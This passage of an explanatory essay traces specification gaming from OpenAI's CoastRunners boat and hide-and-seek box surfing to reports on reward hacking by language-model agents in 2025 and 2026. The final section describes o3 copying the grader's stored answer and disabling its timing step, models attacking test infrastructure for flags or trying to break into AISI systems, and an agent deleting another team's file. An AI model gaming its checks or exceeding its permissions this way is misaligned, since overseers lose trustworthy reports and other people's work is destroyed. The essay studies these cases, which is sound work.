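A boat-racing agent that OpenAI trained three years earlier is a much clearer case of specification gaming. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a computer game whose aim, most people would say, is to finish a race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and trained the agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

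The two cases need different fixes. Better physics would not stop the boat game's agent from circling, because circling earns more points than racing. OpenAI would have to reward something else to make it race. In hide-and-seek, the reward could stay the same because it measured what the game was about. The mistake was an assumption about how simulated bodies move. If agents could push themselves along only while touching the floor, box surfing would disappear and the seekers would look for hiders in other ways.

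That argument assumes the intended outcome is for seekers to find hiders, but OpenAI ran the experiment for a different purpose. Baker and colleagues present their results as evidence that competition can produce "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior". Box surfing helps seekers win the game, but it falls short of that aim because it would not work with a real crate.

### A broad and a narrow meaning

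Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" broadly. They count choosing the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of specifying a task, so a false assumption about the environment is also a fault in the specification. They treat exploiting simulator bugs as one class of specification gaming. Their example is a simulated robot that had to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

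They also argue that such cases are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction". Designers work with a simplified picture of the world, and an agent can exploit whatever the picture leaves out. For instance, a system that directs road traffic might exploit a security hole in the routing software because its designers never considered that the software might have one.

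The narrow view reserves the term for cases where the objective is faulty. Krakovna was closer to this view in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), which introduced her public list of cases. She wrote that gaming occurs "when the objective is poorly specified" and the resulting solution doesn't solve the problem the designer had in mind. She admitted that the category was "somewhat vague" and said she meant clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor.

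Rudner and Toner (2021) fall somewhere between the two in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define specification as telling a machine-learning system what its designers want, and they discuss it almost entirely in terms of the objective function, the formula that training optimises. Yet their examples of gaming include simulated robots "surfing" on boxes. Their definition of gaming allows this because it covers systems that reach the specified objective by techniques "totally disconnected from what the operator wanted".

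The narrow view is more useful for finding what needs repair, but the broad view describes training more accurately, since training reinforces sensible use of a ramp in the same way as exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics.

But training also reinforces fort building, which nobody calls gaming, so anyone who holds the broad view needs another way to tell a loophole from a good idea. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to do this. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. At one end is a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead. At the other end is Move 37, which astonished Go experts and proved pivotal in a game that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Quanta Magazine put box surfing near the Move 37 end,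 calling it a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main strategies from OpenAI's games, with the boat for comparison.

| Strategy | Was the objective met as intended? | Did it need a gap in the simulated physics? |
|---|---|---|
| Building forts | yes | no |
| Climbing in by a ramp | yes | no |
| Box surfing | yes, but by an unintended route | yes |
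| Throwing ramps out of the arena | yes, but by an unintended route | yes |
| Trapping the seekers | yes, though OpenAI expected a fort | no |
| Running away behind a barrier | no, the hiders abandoned the game | no |
| Circling in the boat race | no | no |

Running away is the hide-and-seek strategy most like the boat's, and it is specification gaming on either view. The hiders who ran away collected full reward, but there was effectively no game of hide-and-seek left. The physics worked correctly, and part of OpenAI's remedy was to change the reward.

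Trapping the seekers, by contrast, is better described as a good solution that nobody had thought of than as a loophole. In the food-protection game, the hiders' task was to keep the seekers from collecting food. The hiders cannot move for the last 60 of the game's 200 time steps, so whatever they have built must hold without them. They learned to close the trap with two long boxes, which achieved the objective and relied on sound physics. Baker and colleagues wrote that "unfortunately" the large fort they expected did not appear, but a designer's disappointed expectation about the method is weak grounds for calling the trap a loophole.

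Box surfing and the thrown ramps count as specification gaming only under the broad view. They show how a trained agent can find a false assumption its designers made about the world, but they are poor examples of a badly chosen reward.

### Who has used the example, and from which source

OpenAI was the first to describe the agents as breaking something, an idea that also appears in the video's title. Before the video came out, OpenAI wrote in its announcement of 17 September 2019, which The Sociable reproduced, that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics".

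Journalists quickly began describing the agents' tricks as exploits or cheating. An article that the World Economic Forum republished that month says that seekers learned to "exploit an unintended feature of the game world", and Engadget put cheating in its headline. *Ready or Not*, a news item from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, says the agents end up "hacking the game world's physics".

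In AI safety, the examples probably spread mainly through Krakovna's list. One reader of her 2018 post commented that people referred to it often and that concrete examples were a valuable shortcut for explaining safety problems. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of the list, includes four behaviours in its hide-and-seek entry: box surfing, endless running, hiders removing ramps and seekers using ramps to launch themselves upwards. The entry omits fort building, ordinary ramp use and the trapped seekers. The list also follows the broad view elsewhere, since it includes the robot arm that succeeded in getting hold of its box despite its disabled gripper.

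The hide-and-seek entry cites OpenAI's post as its source and credits the writer Gwern Branwen with the example. It doesn't mention Two Minute Papers, although the list cites YouTube videos when examples come from them, as it does with Code Bullet's video for the sliding robot. Rudner and Toner's endnote on surfing cites the part of OpenAI's post about surprising behaviours and the anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues, and refers readers to Krakovna's list for more. It doesn't cite OpenAI's paper or the Two Minute Papers video.

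Teachers and students also worked from OpenAI's material. Ortega and Rodríguez dated their coursework 8 October 2019, three weeks after the release. Leroy used the experiment in April 2020 to teach the basic mathematics of reinforcement learning, and put the address of OpenAI's post on his slides. Both the coursework and the slides take their titles from the post, whose title differs slightly from the paper's.

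The known uses of the video itself are fewer and more casual. They include the 2020 list of recommended AI resources and the forum thread where viewers discussed it. Some of those viewers talked about exploits, but as a problem for game designers. One compared the agents to people who find loopholes in multiplayer games, and another thought opponents who exploited every rule would soon be no fun to play against.

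The evidence that the video spread box surfing as an example of specification gaming is therefore weak, but citations can't rule it out. The video's description links to the same OpenAI post that Krakovna's list and the CSET brief cite, so a writer who discovered box surfing through the video and followed the link would have cited the same post. The channel's audience is so large that this has probably happened, but there is no way to tell how often.

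### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers have reported similar behaviour in agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They usually call it reward hacking or cheating. One of the clearest accounts is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do. In one test, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the grading software for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned it. It also switched off a step that the software needed to measure the running time. o3 got a nearly perfect score without writing a fast program, which makes this case more like the boat than like box surfing.

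Like the agents of 2019, these models were trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, and designers rarely foresee every way to earn one. But the seekers learned to surf in the same game that rewarded them for it, while METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR's explanation is that the model learned to cheat on similar tasks during training and continued to do so in the tests. Seeing how the scoring worked may also have encouraged the cheating. In one set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs, while in another, where it could read the whole scoring function, cheating was more than 43 times as common. METR notes that the second set was also harder, which could explain some of the gap.

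The main difference is that a language model gets its task in words and can answer questions about it. Nothing in the data that the hide-and-seek agents received described what OpenAI wanted. METR says the same of the boat agent, which did not know how people meant the game to be played and so could not have known that it was gaming anything. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics program, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

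The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the plan as unwanted when asked, but they don't show that it considered this beforehand, so they aren't enough to conclude that such models knowingly cheat. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published later by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI thinks that some of them may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

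In AISI's computer security tests, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, and the rules limit where it may look. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least sometimes. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates included 9.1% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

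Like a surfing seeker, a model that gets the flag by attacking the testing software reaches the goal by a route its designers failed to close. But AISI had forbidden that route in writing, whereas no rule barred the seekers from getting on the boxes.

One of AISI's cases closely resembles the traffic system that Krakovna and colleagues imagined in 2020. AISI had mistakenly set up an unsolvable test. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. Rudner and Toner had argued in 2021 that simulator exploits usually come to light before a system is in use, and so matter less to policymakers than slow, hidden failures. Their argument was reasonable for robots in a simulated arena, but it is less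 so for agents that can reach the internet from inside a test.

Written instructions can reduce cheating, though METR's results suggested otherwise. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure helped cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even with the strictest wording, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. No comparable experiment was possible in 2019, because the only way to discourage a seeker from surfing was to change the simulator or the reward.

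Differences between models can be larger still. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The wide range in Gray Swan's results, even between models from the same company, fits that conclusion.

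All these rates depend on what the testers count as cheating. METR admits that the line can be "surprisingly ambiguous". On one programming task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, and METR decided to count this as reward hacking. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Box surfing would probably not count as cheating by these criteria, because the seeker doesn't tamper with the scoring, it does find the hiders, and nobody had set limits on where it could go.
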